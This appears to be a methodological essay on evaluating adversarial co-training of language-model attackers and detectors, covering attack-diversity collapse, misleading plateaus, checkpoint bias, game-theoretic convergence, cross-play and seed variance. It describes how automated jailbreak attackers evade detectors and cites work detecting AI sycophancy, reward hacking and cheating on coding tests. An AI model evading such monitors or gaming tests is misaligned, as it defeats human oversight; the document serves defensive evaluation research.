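An attacker can have plenty of successes to learn from and still settle on a few attacks. Tava set out to find where in the loop this narrowing begins, and measured it with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. For each of 26 requests kept out of training, the attacker wrote eight attacks. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between pairs of attacks on request $b$ after $u$ attacker updates. The attack diversity retention is

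$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as at the start, and 0.5 means the average distance has halved.

Tava ran three versions of the loop once each, with the same seed: normal co-training, a frozen defender, and co-training with the attacker's learning rate halved. After 12 iterations, diversity retention was 0.89 with co-training and 0.50 with the frozen defender. After 24 iterations, it was 0.55 and 0.52, and 0.71 with the slower attacker. In the co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over iterations 21 to 24. A changing defender seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. Tava's preferred explanation is that the attacker is rewarded only for success. The successful attacks were more alike than the rest from the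 first iteration, so training on them would make the next batch more alike too.

The measure depends on one embedding model, and its distances are affected by the length of the attacks, which grew during training. Adjusting for length raises the co-trained run's final value from 0.55 to 0.68. A measure based on shared three-word sequences showed no comparable decline, but it could change little because attacks on the same request shared few such sequences to begin with.

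Narrowing can make a plateau misleading because accuracy is an average over whatever attacks the attacker produces. Suppose 88% of the attacks in the running example follow one pattern that the detector always catches, and the detector misses half of the remaining 12%. The overall miss rate is then 6%, as in the running example, but an attacker who avoided the common pattern would get through half the time. To check for this, the researchers would need to group the attacks by pattern and report the miss rate for each group, along with a measure of diversity for every round.

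### A side that learns too little

A plot of pair accuracy alone would have shown the defender in Tava's co-trained run converging to a perfect score, even though the narrowed attacker was still winning. The defender learned from preference pairs, each with a preferred response and a response to avoid for the same prompt. Tava's pair accuracy is the share of the last 20 training pairs in an update for which the updated defender favours the preferred response more strongly than the original model did. It was 100% in every round from 8 to 12, the last of the run, where a round is two attacker iterations followed by one defender update. Meanwhile, the share of training attacks that succeeded against the current defender rose from 16–34% in iterations 7 to 12 to 57–65% in iterations 21 to 24.

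Pair accuracy is an easy test because it uses pairs the defender has just trained on and requires only an improvement over the original model. If the original defender was 1,000 times more likely to give the harmful response than the refusal, and the updated one is 100 times more likely, the pair counts as correct. This second weakness probably wasn't the main problem, because the training loss on these pairs, which is about 0.69 for an unchanged model, fell from 0.62 in the first round to between 0.02 and 0.06 in the last two. The defender had learned its pairs thoroughly, but what it learned didn't carry over well enough to the next attacks.

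Unequal training budgets may explain part of this. Each defender update took about 12 optimisation steps, while each attacker update took up to 64 and happened twice as often. The steps aren't equivalent, since the two models and their training methods differ, but Tava accepts that more defender training might have changed the result. The effect sizes are also uncertain, because diversity retention in the co-trained and frozen-defender runs differed by 0.16 after two iterations with identical settings. A single run can prove that perfect pair accuracy can coexist with an attacker that usually wins, but estimating how often this happens would take more runs.

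When the attacker learns too little, the detector looks better than it is. Tava scored attacks from all three runs against the same untrained defender, so any difference in success came from the attackers. After 12 iterations, 50% of attacks from the normal co-trained attacker succeeded, but only 16% from the one with half the learning rate. By iteration 24, the slower attacker had reached 53%. A reader who saw only the first 12 iterations could easily mistake a slow attacker for a strong defender. Many training programs also shrink the learning rate towards zero during a run, so both models stop changing when the learning-rate schedule ends, and the curve has to flatten. Restoring the learning rate and continuing to train the attacker against the frozen detector would show how much of the plateau was due to the schedule.

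A penalty for moving away from the initial model can hold an attacker back in a similar way. Researchers add such penalties to keep the attacker's text fluent. If the attacker earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and pays $\beta$ times its divergence from the initial model, the best distribution of attacks it can learn is

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the initial model's probability of writing attack $a$. Every successful attack becomes more likely by the same factor, so the odds of success increase by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and no more. Take an initial model that gets past the detector 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, a perfectly trained attacker levels off at a success rate of about 7%. With $\beta = 0.2$ it levels off at about 60%, against the same detector. The 6% miss rate in the running example could therefore be mostly a consequence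 of the penalty, and lowering $\beta$ against the frozen detector would reveal it.

Beigi and colleagues call their reward-hacking attacker the Hacker and their detector the Auditor. When they varied the Hacker's penalty weight between 0.05 and 0.20, the Auditor's final AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.82. Cutting the weight on the Hacker's reward for evading the Auditor from 0.5 to 0.1 had a larger effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.75. This suggests that the Auditor is less well trained when the Hacker gets little reward for evading it.

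The detector can also lose its ability to learn. In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for attacks on industrial equipment, using a simulated chemical plant and a real robotic arm. During long training, their detector improved steadily at first and later got markedly worse. They attribute this to neurons that become inactive, and their system, Evo-Defender, resets such neurons as it trains. To check whether this has caused a plateau, researchers could train a new detector on all the attacks collected so far. If it clearly outperforms the old one on new attacks, the old detector was causing the plateau.

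### Rules that produce a flat line

Some training procedures produce plateaus by design. Beigi and colleagues worried that the Hacker would have nothing to learn from if the Auditor got too far ahead. After 200 warm-up steps, they therefore update the Auditor only when its average confidence that the Hacker's recent outputs are genuine exceeds 0.5, which means the Hacker is fooling it. Otherwise, the Auditor stays fixed while the Hacker continues to train.

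Under this rule, training pushes the Auditor's confidence in the Hacker's outputs back down whenever it rises above 0.5, so a plot of this confidence would tend to settle around or below 0.5 whether the Auditor is good or mediocre. The number of Auditor updates per hundred Hacker updates is more informative. If that number keeps falling, either the Auditor has become harder to fool or the Hacker has stalled for one of the reasons above.

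The Hacker also trains against a slow-moving average of past Auditors, which keeps its target stable. After each Auditor update, the average moves 0.5% of the way towards the new version, so it takes about 138 updates to close half of any gap. Testing the current Auditor against the current Hacker would therefore favour the Auditor, because the Hacker has trained against older versions.

Beigi and colleagues publish the Auditor's final performance but no curve of its detection rate during the game. The final AUROC was 0.82 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 0.79 for padded answers and 0.84 for cheating on coding tests. Moving the update threshold to 0.4 lowered the average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78, and moving the threshold to 0.7 lowered the average to 0.80. They used three seeds but don't report the spread between them, so it is hard to know whether differences this small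 are real.

A stopping rule has a stronger effect, because it decides where the curve ends. Evo-Defender's training repeats until the detector's performance stays above a chosen threshold, so every run that meets the rule ends with high measured performance. Hu and colleagues found that with some settings, repeated runs never converged. But chance can also trigger the rule. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and never improves. Each round tests it on 20 new attacks, and training stops when it catches at least 19 of them in three rounds running. The detector has a 39% chance of meeting this standard in any one round, and a 6% chance of meeting it in three particular rounds in a row. Over 40 rounds, the chance of at least one such streak is about 80%. After a streak, the researchers would report that the detector had converged to a catch rate of at least 95%.

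A test on attacks that played no part in the stopping decision corrects for this. On the chemical plant, Evo-Defender's finished detector caught 97.1% of the 205 successful attacks in its training set and 86.4% of 103 unseen ones. The same program generated both sets, so detection fell by more than ten points even on mildly novel attacks. That program is also a weaker adversary than the ones above, because its search doesn't reward attacks for getting past the detector. It favours attacks that differ from earlier ones and that push sensor readings towards or beyond their safety limits. The detector's mistakes only determine which data go into the next round of training. A plateau in such a loop means that the detector has caught up with a varied source of attacks that doesn't search for ways to evade it.

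Plotting choices can also add flat stretches to a curve. To compare versions of Evo-Defender, Hu and colleagues ran each version five times, and the runs stopped at different points. They made the runs equally long by cutting them or repeating the final value, dropped the highest and lowest values, and averaged the rest. This is reasonable for comparing how much data each version needed, which was their purpose. The full system met the stopping rule after 68 data logs, against 224 for the plainest version. But the right-hand end of such a curve can consist partly of repeated values, which don't show what further training would have done. Marking how many runs were still going at each point would avoid this problem. Accuracy can change suddenly even after a stable stretch, as it did on the robotic arm, where one of the reduced versions lost accuracy sharply between rounds 60 and 61.

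Yang and colleagues also have a rule that ends training early if attack success stays below 5% on the training tasks, or below 3% on separate validation tasks, for five rounds in a row. The rule apparently didn't determine the length of the curves in the table above, since the run with the fixed attack suite was at 4.5% within three rounds and continued for six more.

### Choosing which checkpoint to report

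The running example reports the detector from the last round. Researchers often report the best round instead, which biases the result upwards. Suppose all 40 checkpoints have a true accuracy of 96%, and the researchers test each one on 1,000 fresh cases. The measured accuracies will scatter around 96% with a standard error of 0.62 points. The largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.16 standard errors above the mean, so the best checkpoint will score about

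$$96\% + 2.16\times 0.62 \approx 97.3\%.$$

The extra 1.3 points are due to chance and would disappear on average if the researchers tested the chosen checkpoint on another 1,000 cases from the same sources.

Co-training makes the bias worse, because the best score may come from the round with the weakest attacker. If changes in the attacker alone give the accuracy a standard deviation of one point across rounds, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2+0.62^2}\approx 1.18$ points and the expected inflation rises to about 2.5 points. Neither a larger test nor a retest against the same weak attacker would remove the part of the inflation that comes from the attacker. To compare checkpoints fairly, researchers would have to test all of them on the same attacks, preferably a pool drawn from many rounds.

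Always taking the last checkpoint avoids the selection bias but can produce a worse detector. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this for image classifiers in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). Their networks kept improving against attacks on the training images, but accuracy against attacks on new images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined. This pattern became known as robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak matched the gains of almost all the refinements to adversarial training that others had recently proposed. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) that training on altered copies of the images reduced the decline, provided they also averaged the network's weights during training.

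To stop early without inflating the score, researchers usually split the data in three. They train on one part, use the second to decide when to stop or which checkpoint to keep, and test the chosen checkpoint once on the third. Yang and colleagues split their AgentDojo data this way by user instruction, so no instruction appears in more than one part. In a co-training loop, the attacks need the same separation as the tasks. If the last-round attacker supplies the attacks for all three parts, the final test can't show whether the chosen checkpoint works only against that attacker.

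## Convergence in a game between attacker and detector

When a curve is flat because two models keep cancelling each other's gains, they may be cycling through the same strategies. Suppose the attacker drops a trick once the detector has learned to catch it, the detector then stops recognising it, and the attacker starts using it again. Each update improves a model against its current opponent, but after a few rounds both models are back where they started. Simione and Nolfi (2019), summarising earlier experiments in which two populations evolved against each other, report that such cycles were the most common outcome.

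### Two detectors and two attack families

A very small game is enough to produce such a cycle. Attacks come in two families, A and B, and there are two possible detectors, each tuned to one family. Both detectors have the same false-alarm rate, so only the share of attacks they catch matters:

| | Attacks from family A | Attacks from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector tuned to A | 96% | 40% |
| Detector tuned to B | 40% | 96% |

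Suppose the attacker and detector take turns, each choosing its best response to the other's current choice. At first the attacker uses attack A, the detector is tuned to A, and the catch rate is 96%. The attacker switches to attack B and the rate falls to 40%, then the detector switches to B and the rate returns to 96%. The attacker goes back to A (40%), the detector follows (96%), and the cycle repeats. Researchers who measure the rate only after detector updates will see 96% every time, even though it falls to 40% whenever the attacker moves.

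The detector can do better by choosing at random, with equal probability, which of the two versions labels each input. It then catches 68% of attacks from either family, the average of 96% and 40%. Any other mix catches less than 68% of one family, so this is the most the detector can guarantee. The attacker can likewise hold any detector to 68% by choosing between the families with equal probability. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and 68% is the value of the game.

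The value depends on which detectors are available. If a larger network could catch 90% of both families, the detector would always use that network and the cycle would stop. Cycling can therefore mean that no available detector handles both families, or that one exists but training only on the latest attacks never finds it.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from this guarantee. If $v$ is the value of the game and $c(D,a)$ is the share of attacks of type $a$ that detector $D$ catches, then

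$$\text{exploitability}(D) = v - \min_a c(D,a).$$

Either detector on its own has an exploitability of $68-40=28$ points. A detector that uses the A version 70% of the time catches 56.8% of attacks from family B, so its exploitability is $68-56.8=11.2$ points. The equal mix has an exploitability of zero.

In most real games nobody knows $v$. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used NashConv, a measure that doesn't require it. NashConv adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's strategy stays fixed. When the detector is tuned to A and the attacker uses A, the detector can gain nothing and the attacker can gain 56 points, so NashConv is 56. This total combines the detector's 28 points with 28 for the attacker, which gets only 4% of its attacks through when it could guarantee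 32%. Some papers call this total "exploitability", so a reader has to check whether a figure covers one player or both.

Both measures require a best response. For a neural network, researchers can only approximate one by training an attacker against the frozen detector, so the attacker's performance gives a lower bound on exploitability.

Low exploitability doesn't imply a high score against weak opponents. Lanctot and colleagues compared several learning methods on Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough for exact calculation. Neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability than the two methods they had developed, but their methods won more against a set of fixed opponents. Similarly, a detector with the best worst-case performance could come second on a standard collection of attacks.

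### Four meanings of "converges"

A paper that reports convergence could mean any of these:

1. The score settles: $\text{acc}(D_t,A_t)$ stops changing.
2. The parameters settle: the weights of both models stop changing.
3. The average of past strategies nears equilibrium: a detector that picks one of its past checkpoints at random for each input has exploitability close to zero.
4. The final strategy nears equilibrium: the last checkpoint has exploitability close to zero by itself.

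None of these guarantees the next. In the alternating game above, the score after each detector update stays constant while the detector keeps changing. If the learning rate falls to zero when the detector is tuned to A and the attacker is still using A, all the weights stop changing, but the detector's exploitability is 28 points. Each further round then moves the average of the detector's past strategies closer to this exploitable detector.

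Alternation also separates the last two meanings. Half of the past detectors are tuned to A and half to B, so a random draw from the history catches 68% of either family. The latest detector is always 28 points short of that. The running example reports a single checkpoint, so a result about averages would only help if the researchers kept all 40 detectors and drew one at random for each input. (Averaging the weights of the 40 networks is a different operation, and the result doesn't cover it.)

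The average does well partly because the table is symmetric. Suppose the detector tuned to B catches 60% of family A instead of 40%. The same cycle continues and the history is still half and half, but the equilibrium now uses the A version only 39% of the time and catches 74.1% of either family. The half-and-half mix catches only 68% of family B, so an attacker can use B to hold detection about 6 points below the equilibrium rate.

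### What the convergence theorems assume

The standard result about averages uses the notion of regret, which is how much better a player would have done with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the probabilities with which the detector and the attacker choose among their options in round $t$, and let $c(x_t,y_t)$ be the resulting catch rate. After $T$ rounds, their regrets are

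$$R_D=\max_x\sum_t c(x,y_t)-\sum_t c(x_t,y_t),\qquad R_A=\sum_t c(x_t,y_t)-\min_y\sum_t c(x_t,y).$$

When we add the two, the catch rates from actual play cancel. Since $c$ is linear in each player's probabilities, the remaining sums depend only on the average strategies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$:

$$\frac{R_D+R_A}{T}=\max_x c(x,\bar y)-\min_y c(\bar x,y).$$

The right-hand side is the NashConv of the average strategies. If both players' regret per round shrinks to zero, these averages approach equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues call this a folk theorem. It doesn't apply to the final strategies, which simple learning rules drive away from equilibrium in the two-family game.

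To see why, let $u$ run from −1 (the detector always uses the B version) to 1 (always the A version), and let $w$ do the same for the attacker's choice of family. The catch rate is then $68+28uw$, and the equilibrium is at $u=w=0$. The detector gains by moving $u$ in the direction of $w$, and the attacker gains by moving $w$ away from $u$. If both take small steps at the same time,

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\eta w_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta u_t,$$

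and squaring and adding gives

$$u_{t+1}^2+w_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(u_t^2+w_t^2).$$

The distance from equilibrium grows with every step. With $\eta=0.1$, the strategies circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and their distance from it grows by about 37% each time, until one strategy reaches the limit of its range.

Bailey and Piliouras (2019) point out in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that a family of common learning rules keeps the players' current strategies away from equilibrium in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, even though the literature typically describes these rules as converging. They also proved that for one of the rules, online gradient descent with a step size that never shrinks, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds in two-by-two zero-sum games. The average strategies therefore approach the equilibrium even though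 the current ones do not.

Multiplicative weights, a related rule, multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that depends on how well that option has done. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) analyses a version in which players draw their moves at random and learn from the results. Actual play concentrates around deterministic strategies, even in Matching Pennies, a coin game with the same structure as the two-family game, where the equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

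If the attacker responds to the detector's new position instead of its old one, the outward spiral becomes a closed loop. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder et al., 2018) studies this in generative adversarial networks, which train a generator of fake data against a discriminator that tries to tell fake from real, a setup very close to co-training an attacker and a detector. In the paper's smallest example, each side has one adjustable number, and the only equilibrium sets both to zero. Alternating updates circle that point without settling on it, so this kind of training has no general guarantee of convergence without added regularisation, even from a nearby start. A survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), summarises the paper's positive result that, with a suitable penalty term and a small learning rate, training converges if it starts close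 enough to an equilibrium.

Some methods guarantee that the strategies themselves converge to equilibrium. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves this for a method in which players update against approximate best responses instead of the opponent's current strategy. The guarantee holds if the game is zero-sum and has a unique equilibrium, both players start by choosing uniformly among their options, and the step size is small enough. Almost all zero-sum games have a unique equilibrium. In the asymmetric version of the two-family game, a detector that learned this way would settle on the 39% mix.

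Another option is the double oracle algorithm, which Lanctot and colleagues generalise. It keeps a list of strategies for each player, solves the game restricted to those lists, adds each player's best response to the solution, and repeats. Suppose the two-family game starts with only the A detector and family A. The attacker adds family B, and the detector responds by adding the B version. The lists now cover the full game, and its solution is the equal mix, which neither player can improve on by adding a strategy. The algorithm always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game of this kind, but it may have to list every strategy first.

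There are too many possible text attacks to list, and deep networks also break the assumptions in other ways. The regret theorems need a payoff that is linear in the probabilities, but a network's errors depend non-linearly on its weights. Training also estimates each update from a sample of attacks, and best responses are only approximate. A guarantee that holds only near an equilibrium is hard to use because nobody knows whether training started near one.

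The cancellation in the proof also requires one player's gain to be the other's loss. A penalty that depends only on the detector, such as one for false alarms, is harmless because adding the same term to the attacker's reward makes the game zero-sum again without changing what the attacker should do. Mismatched objectives are a bigger problem. Suppose the attacker earns 1 whenever the detector gives its attack a probability $p$ below 0.5, while the detector minimises the logarithmic loss $-\ln p$. Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.49 cuts the detector's loss from 4.6 to 0.7 but leaves the attacker's reward at 1. In such general-sum games, low regret does not guarantee that the averages approach a Nash equilibrium.

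Training may still settle when no theorem guarantees it. Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, trained an attacker and a defender on a simulated computer network with four components. The attacker scans and attacks its way towards a target, while the defender strengthens components or monitors them more closely. They trained each setting five times with different seeds. Against a fixed opponent, the learning side quickly settled on a mostly deterministic strategy. When both sides learned, the attacker's win rate stabilised in two scenarios after about 1,000 of 10,000 iterations, and the learned strategies were randomised. In a third scenario, where the network started with weak defences, the win rate swung by growing amounts.

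The swings occurred even though the agents also trained against a pool of their opponent's past versions, a common remedy for cycling. Hammar and Stadler conclude that each side was overfitting to its current opponent. They did not measure exploitability, so the two stable scenarios show that the score converged, and perhaps the strategies did too, but not that the agents reached an equilibrium. Their curves are also averages over the five runs, which can look flat if several runs cycle out of step, so plotting the individual curves as well would be useful.

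### Cross-play between checkpoints

The training curve only covers detectors and attackers from the same round. With saved checkpoints, researchers can also test each detector against the attackers from every other round. For the alternating two-family game, let $A_t$ be the attacker that detector $D_t$ was responding to. Four rounds then give this cross-play matrix:

| | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ | $A_4$ |
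|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | 96% | 40% | 96% | 40% |
| $D_2$ | 40% | 96% | 40% | 96% |
| $D_3$ | 96% | 40% | 96% | 40% |
| $D_4$ | 40% | 96% | 40% | 96% |

The diagonal is the training curve, which stays at 96%. The last row shows that $D_4$ misses most attacks from $A_1$ and $A_3$, which earlier detectors caught easily. In the running example, the full matrix has 1,600 entries, but computing them requires no further training. If the researchers store 500 attacks from each of the 40 attackers, they have to run each detector once on those 20,000 attacks.

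Cliff and Miller proposed this kind of plot in 1995, while studying simulated pursuers and evaders. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) explain in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* that researchers needed it because a curve of success against current opponents is "effectively meaningless" as a sign of progress. In Cliff and Miller's plots, each individual plays only current and earlier opponents, which fills half of the matrix. Steady progress should produce smooth shading, because later individuals beat older opponents by larger margins. A regular cycle should produce diagonal stripes.

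Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 players of rock-paper-scissors for 256 generations. The strategies cycled about every 40 generations, and the stripes in the plot became obvious once they had filtered the image. But none of the 22 plots they found in the literature had regular stripes. Eight showed progress, four were nearly uniform, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. Their experiments showed that tartan can come from irregular cycling or from random drift, so they recommend analysing the strategies as well as the plots. For a detector, this could mean recording which attack patterns dominate each round and checking whether old ones return.

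Suppose the last detector in the running example caught at least 95% of the attacks from each of the 40 attackers. That would rule out the simple cycle above. Simione and Nolfi would call it historical progress, meaning progress against earlier opponents, as distinct from local progress against the current one and global progress against new ones. But the matrix includes only attackers that this run produced. If none of them discovered some third family of attacks, we can't tell from the matrix how the detector would handle it.

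### Cross-play between runs

Attackers from other training runs may have discovered something different. Lanctot and colleagues tested how well agents do with partners from another run, in several simple video games. In laser tag, two agents with a limited field of view move around a map, and an agent scores a point when it has hit the other twice with a light beam. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the seed, and then let agents from different runs play each other for 100 episodes per pairing. If $\bar r_{\text{same}}$ is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and $\bar r_{\text{other}}$ is the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

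$$R_-=\frac{\bar r_{\text{same}}-\bar r_{\text{other}}}{\bar r_{\text{same}}}.$$

On the smallest map, the average fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, the loss was 62.5% and 71.7%. Lanctot and colleagues call this dependence on the training partner "joint policy correlation". In two other games, the loss was only 0.3% when the agents collected apples and 2.2% when they had to find their way to a destination, presumably because these games required no coordination. Training each agent against a mixture of simpler and earlier opponents reduced the three laser-tag losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%.

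The 34.2% is a drop in the combined score of both players when they come from different runs, not a loss of security. In a zero-sum game the two rewards always add up to the same total, so the formula has to use the detector's score alone. Suppose four runs of the two-family game end with two detectors tuned to A and two tuned to B, each paired with the attacker it was responding to. The average catch rate is 96% within runs and 58.7% across runs, a loss of 39%. Cross-play has exposed the weakness without any new attack. But if all four runs happen to stop with the detector tuned to A, every pairing gives 96%, even though each detector is still exploitable by 28 points.

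Two studies from 2026 report small differences in cross-play, both for tasks with a large cooperative element. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a driving policy trained on human drivers in one city and adapted it to another by letting copies of it drive together in a simulator. They then paired policies from five seeds in all 25 combinations. At one checkpoint for the move from Boston to Singapore, cars reached their goal 88.5% of the time, whether the other cars came from the same run or a different one. Results for the other checkpoints and cities were similarly close. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the common starting policy and to a penalty for moving away from it. Although the policies worked well across seeds, their success rate fell when the other cars replayed recorded human trips and didn't react. Wang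 and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of shared conventions, such as expecting another car to give way.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) used a cooperative game called Yokai to test whether partners from another seed are a fair substitute for partners from another team's implementation of the same algorithm. The average scores were 4.89 with partners from other seeds and 4.85 with partners from other implementations, a difference well within the uncertainty. The agents hadn't trained with either group of partners, so the result doesn't measure how much their scores drop without their own training partners. The study also tested only one algorithm, Other-Play, which is designed to stop agents from developing arbitrary conventions.

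The reassuring results for drivers may not hold for detectors. Drivers from different runs are all trained to avoid a crash, so cross-play tests whether they can coordinate. An attacker from another run was trained to get past a different detector. If it gets past this one too, it has found a real weakness, but if it fails, the reason may be that its methods were suited to the other detector. When detectors do worse against unfamiliar attackers and attackers do worse against unfamiliar detectors, the two effects can also cancel in the average, so it helps to report each detector's worst result as well.

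A common starting point helped the drivers coordinate, but here it can make cross-play less informative, because attackers that start as the same language model may all learn the same tricks.

### A steady win rate during a collapse

Testing an agent against a much simpler opponent from outside training can sometimes reveal failures that the training score doesn't show. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other on a ten-by-ten grid. Each agent paints the tile it stands on and can lock a tile so that the opponent can't take it back, and whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5% of games against an opponent that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so the training curve didn't show the drop.

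Singh calls this competitive overfitting and attributes it to co-adaptation, in which each agent specialised in countering the other's habits and lost the ability to play well against anyone else. The collapse was documented in only one run of one algorithm in one game, so it may be unusual. A rising training score can mislead in the same way. In another single run, where the agents' inputs were not rescaled to a common range, the agent won 97% to 100% of its recent games against its training partner but finished with a win rate of only 12.6% against the random player.

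The end state that Singh describes as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow specialists can't literally be one. The game is symmetric, so its value is a 50% win rate, counting a tie as half a win. An equilibrium strategy would average at least 50% against any opponent, including one that moves at random. An agent that wins 21.6% against the random player must therefore have an exploitability of about 28 points or more, allowing for a few ties. The two agents had stopped gaining ground on each other while still far from equilibrium.

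To remedy this, Singh replaced the training partner with the random player in 20% of games and repeated the training with ten seeds. After 12,000 games, the agents won an average of 77.1% of games against the random player, though individual runs varied a lot. This is much higher than the earlier 21.6%, but that figure comes from a single run, and the random player was now part of the training. Finding out whether the random games made the agents better in general would require testing both versions against an opponent that neither had trained against, such as a simple scripted player.

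## How much results differ from one training run to the next

Singh's ten runs used the same code, settings and training length, and differed only in the seed. On average they won 77.1% of their games against the random player, but the best run won 93.9% and the worst 55.7%. If the researchers in the running example retrained their detector with a new seed, its accuracy might change by a fraction of a point or by twenty points, and they can't tell which from one run. Repeated experiments elsewhere give some idea of what to expect, but the spread depends heavily on the setting.

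### What changes between runs

In adversarial training, a new seed changes the attacks from the first round onward, as well as the data order and any random initial weights. An image attack typically starts its search from a random point, and a language model used as an attacker samples each word from a probability distribution.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove all of this variation. Computers round after every addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a language model twice from one seed on their own hardware, with identical initial weights and data order, and then gave both copies the same safety training. The copies agreed barely more than models from different seeds did about which jailbreaks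 worked. Two of Tava's runs, with the same seed and initially identical settings, also diverged within two iterations.

When two models train against each other, small differences can grow. Suppose an attacker happens to find a role-play trick in round 1 of one run and a translation trick in round 1 of another. Training makes each successful trick more common, so the first detector sees mostly role-play and the second mostly translation. But each detector also learns to catch its attacker's favourite trick, which pushes the attacker towards others and can bring the runs back together. If a gap of $d_0$ between two runs changes by a fraction $g$ per round, then after $t$ rounds it is

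$$d_t = d_0(1+g)^t.$$

A single run is not enough to determine $g$. A gap of 0.1 points grows to 4.5 points after 40 rounds if it widens by 10% per round, but shrinks to less than 0.002 points if it narrows by 10% per round.

Reinforcement learning has a similar feedback loop even with one learner, because an agent's behaviour determines which data it learns from next. Researchers in that field noticed early that results vary between runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and showed that the two average curves could look as if they came from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, is a statistical guide to choosing the number of runs.

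### Training seeds and attack seeds

A paper that reports an average "over five seeds" may have trained five detectors, or it may have attacked one detector five times. Write the measured accuracy of detector $i$ under attack seed $j$ as

$$\hat m_{ij} = \mu + T_i + U_{ij} + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the training method's average accuracy and $T_i$ is how far run $i$ lies from it. $U_{ij}$ is the effect of the attack's random choices, and $e_{ij}$ is the sampling error from a limited number of test cases. Attacking one finished detector with many seeds averages out $U$ and $e$, but $T_1$ stays in the result at full size.

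For image classifiers, the effect of the attack seed can be tiny. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They test each classifier with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. When they repeated the test with four attack seeds on four fixed models, the standard deviation of the accuracy was at most 0.018 percentage points. One model, for example, kept 62.82% accuracy, give or take 0.016 points.

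The design of AutoAttack probably helps keep results consistent, because a later attack can make up for an unlucky start by an earlier one. Croce and colleagues also exclude classifiers that randomise their answers or hide the gradients an attacker would follow. Attackers that sample text are likely to vary more. Agreement between attack seeds only means that the same attack gives the same figure each time, and a better attack could still give a much lower one.

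### Small differences in adversarial training

Adversarial training of image classifiers can also give very similar results from one run to the next. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), Wu, Wang and Chen trained the same network five times on CIFAR-10 by the standard method, which attacks every training image with projected gradient descent. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, ranged from 52.28% to 52.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. Five runs of their improved method ranged from 54.73% to 55.13%. The worst of these beat the best standard run by almost two points, so comparing any one of these runs from each method would have shown which method was better.

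The choice of checkpoint and the choice of attack each made much more difference than the seed. In the main experiment on the standard method, Wu and colleagues found that the last checkpoint was 5.6 points less robust than the best one. One network, apparently the first of the five, scored 52.80% against projected gradient descent and 48.81% against AutoAttack, about four points lower.

*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) found similar stability on a harder task, a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. Robust accuracy ranged from 22.12% to 22.52% over five runs. Accuracy on unattacked images varied more for the rarest classes, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, compared with 0.27 for all classes.

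The attackers in these experiments have no trainable weights. They start afresh on each image and follow the same search rule throughout, so they can't learn different strategies in different runs, as a co-trained attacker can. The spread of 0.2 points therefore probably understates how much results would vary in the running example. The comparison with Territory Paint Wars doesn't prove that co-training causes larger differences, though, because the tasks and learning methods also differ.

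### Large differences in certified robustness

When an attack on an image fails, a better attack might still work. Certification rules this out for small changes by proving that no permitted change alters the network's answer. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and a limit $\epsilon$, a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x') = \arg\max f(x) \quad\text{for every } x',$$

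which means that changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ never changes the label. The verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted images at once. If the lowest possible score for the original label is still above the highest possible score for any other, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again, until it succeeds, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

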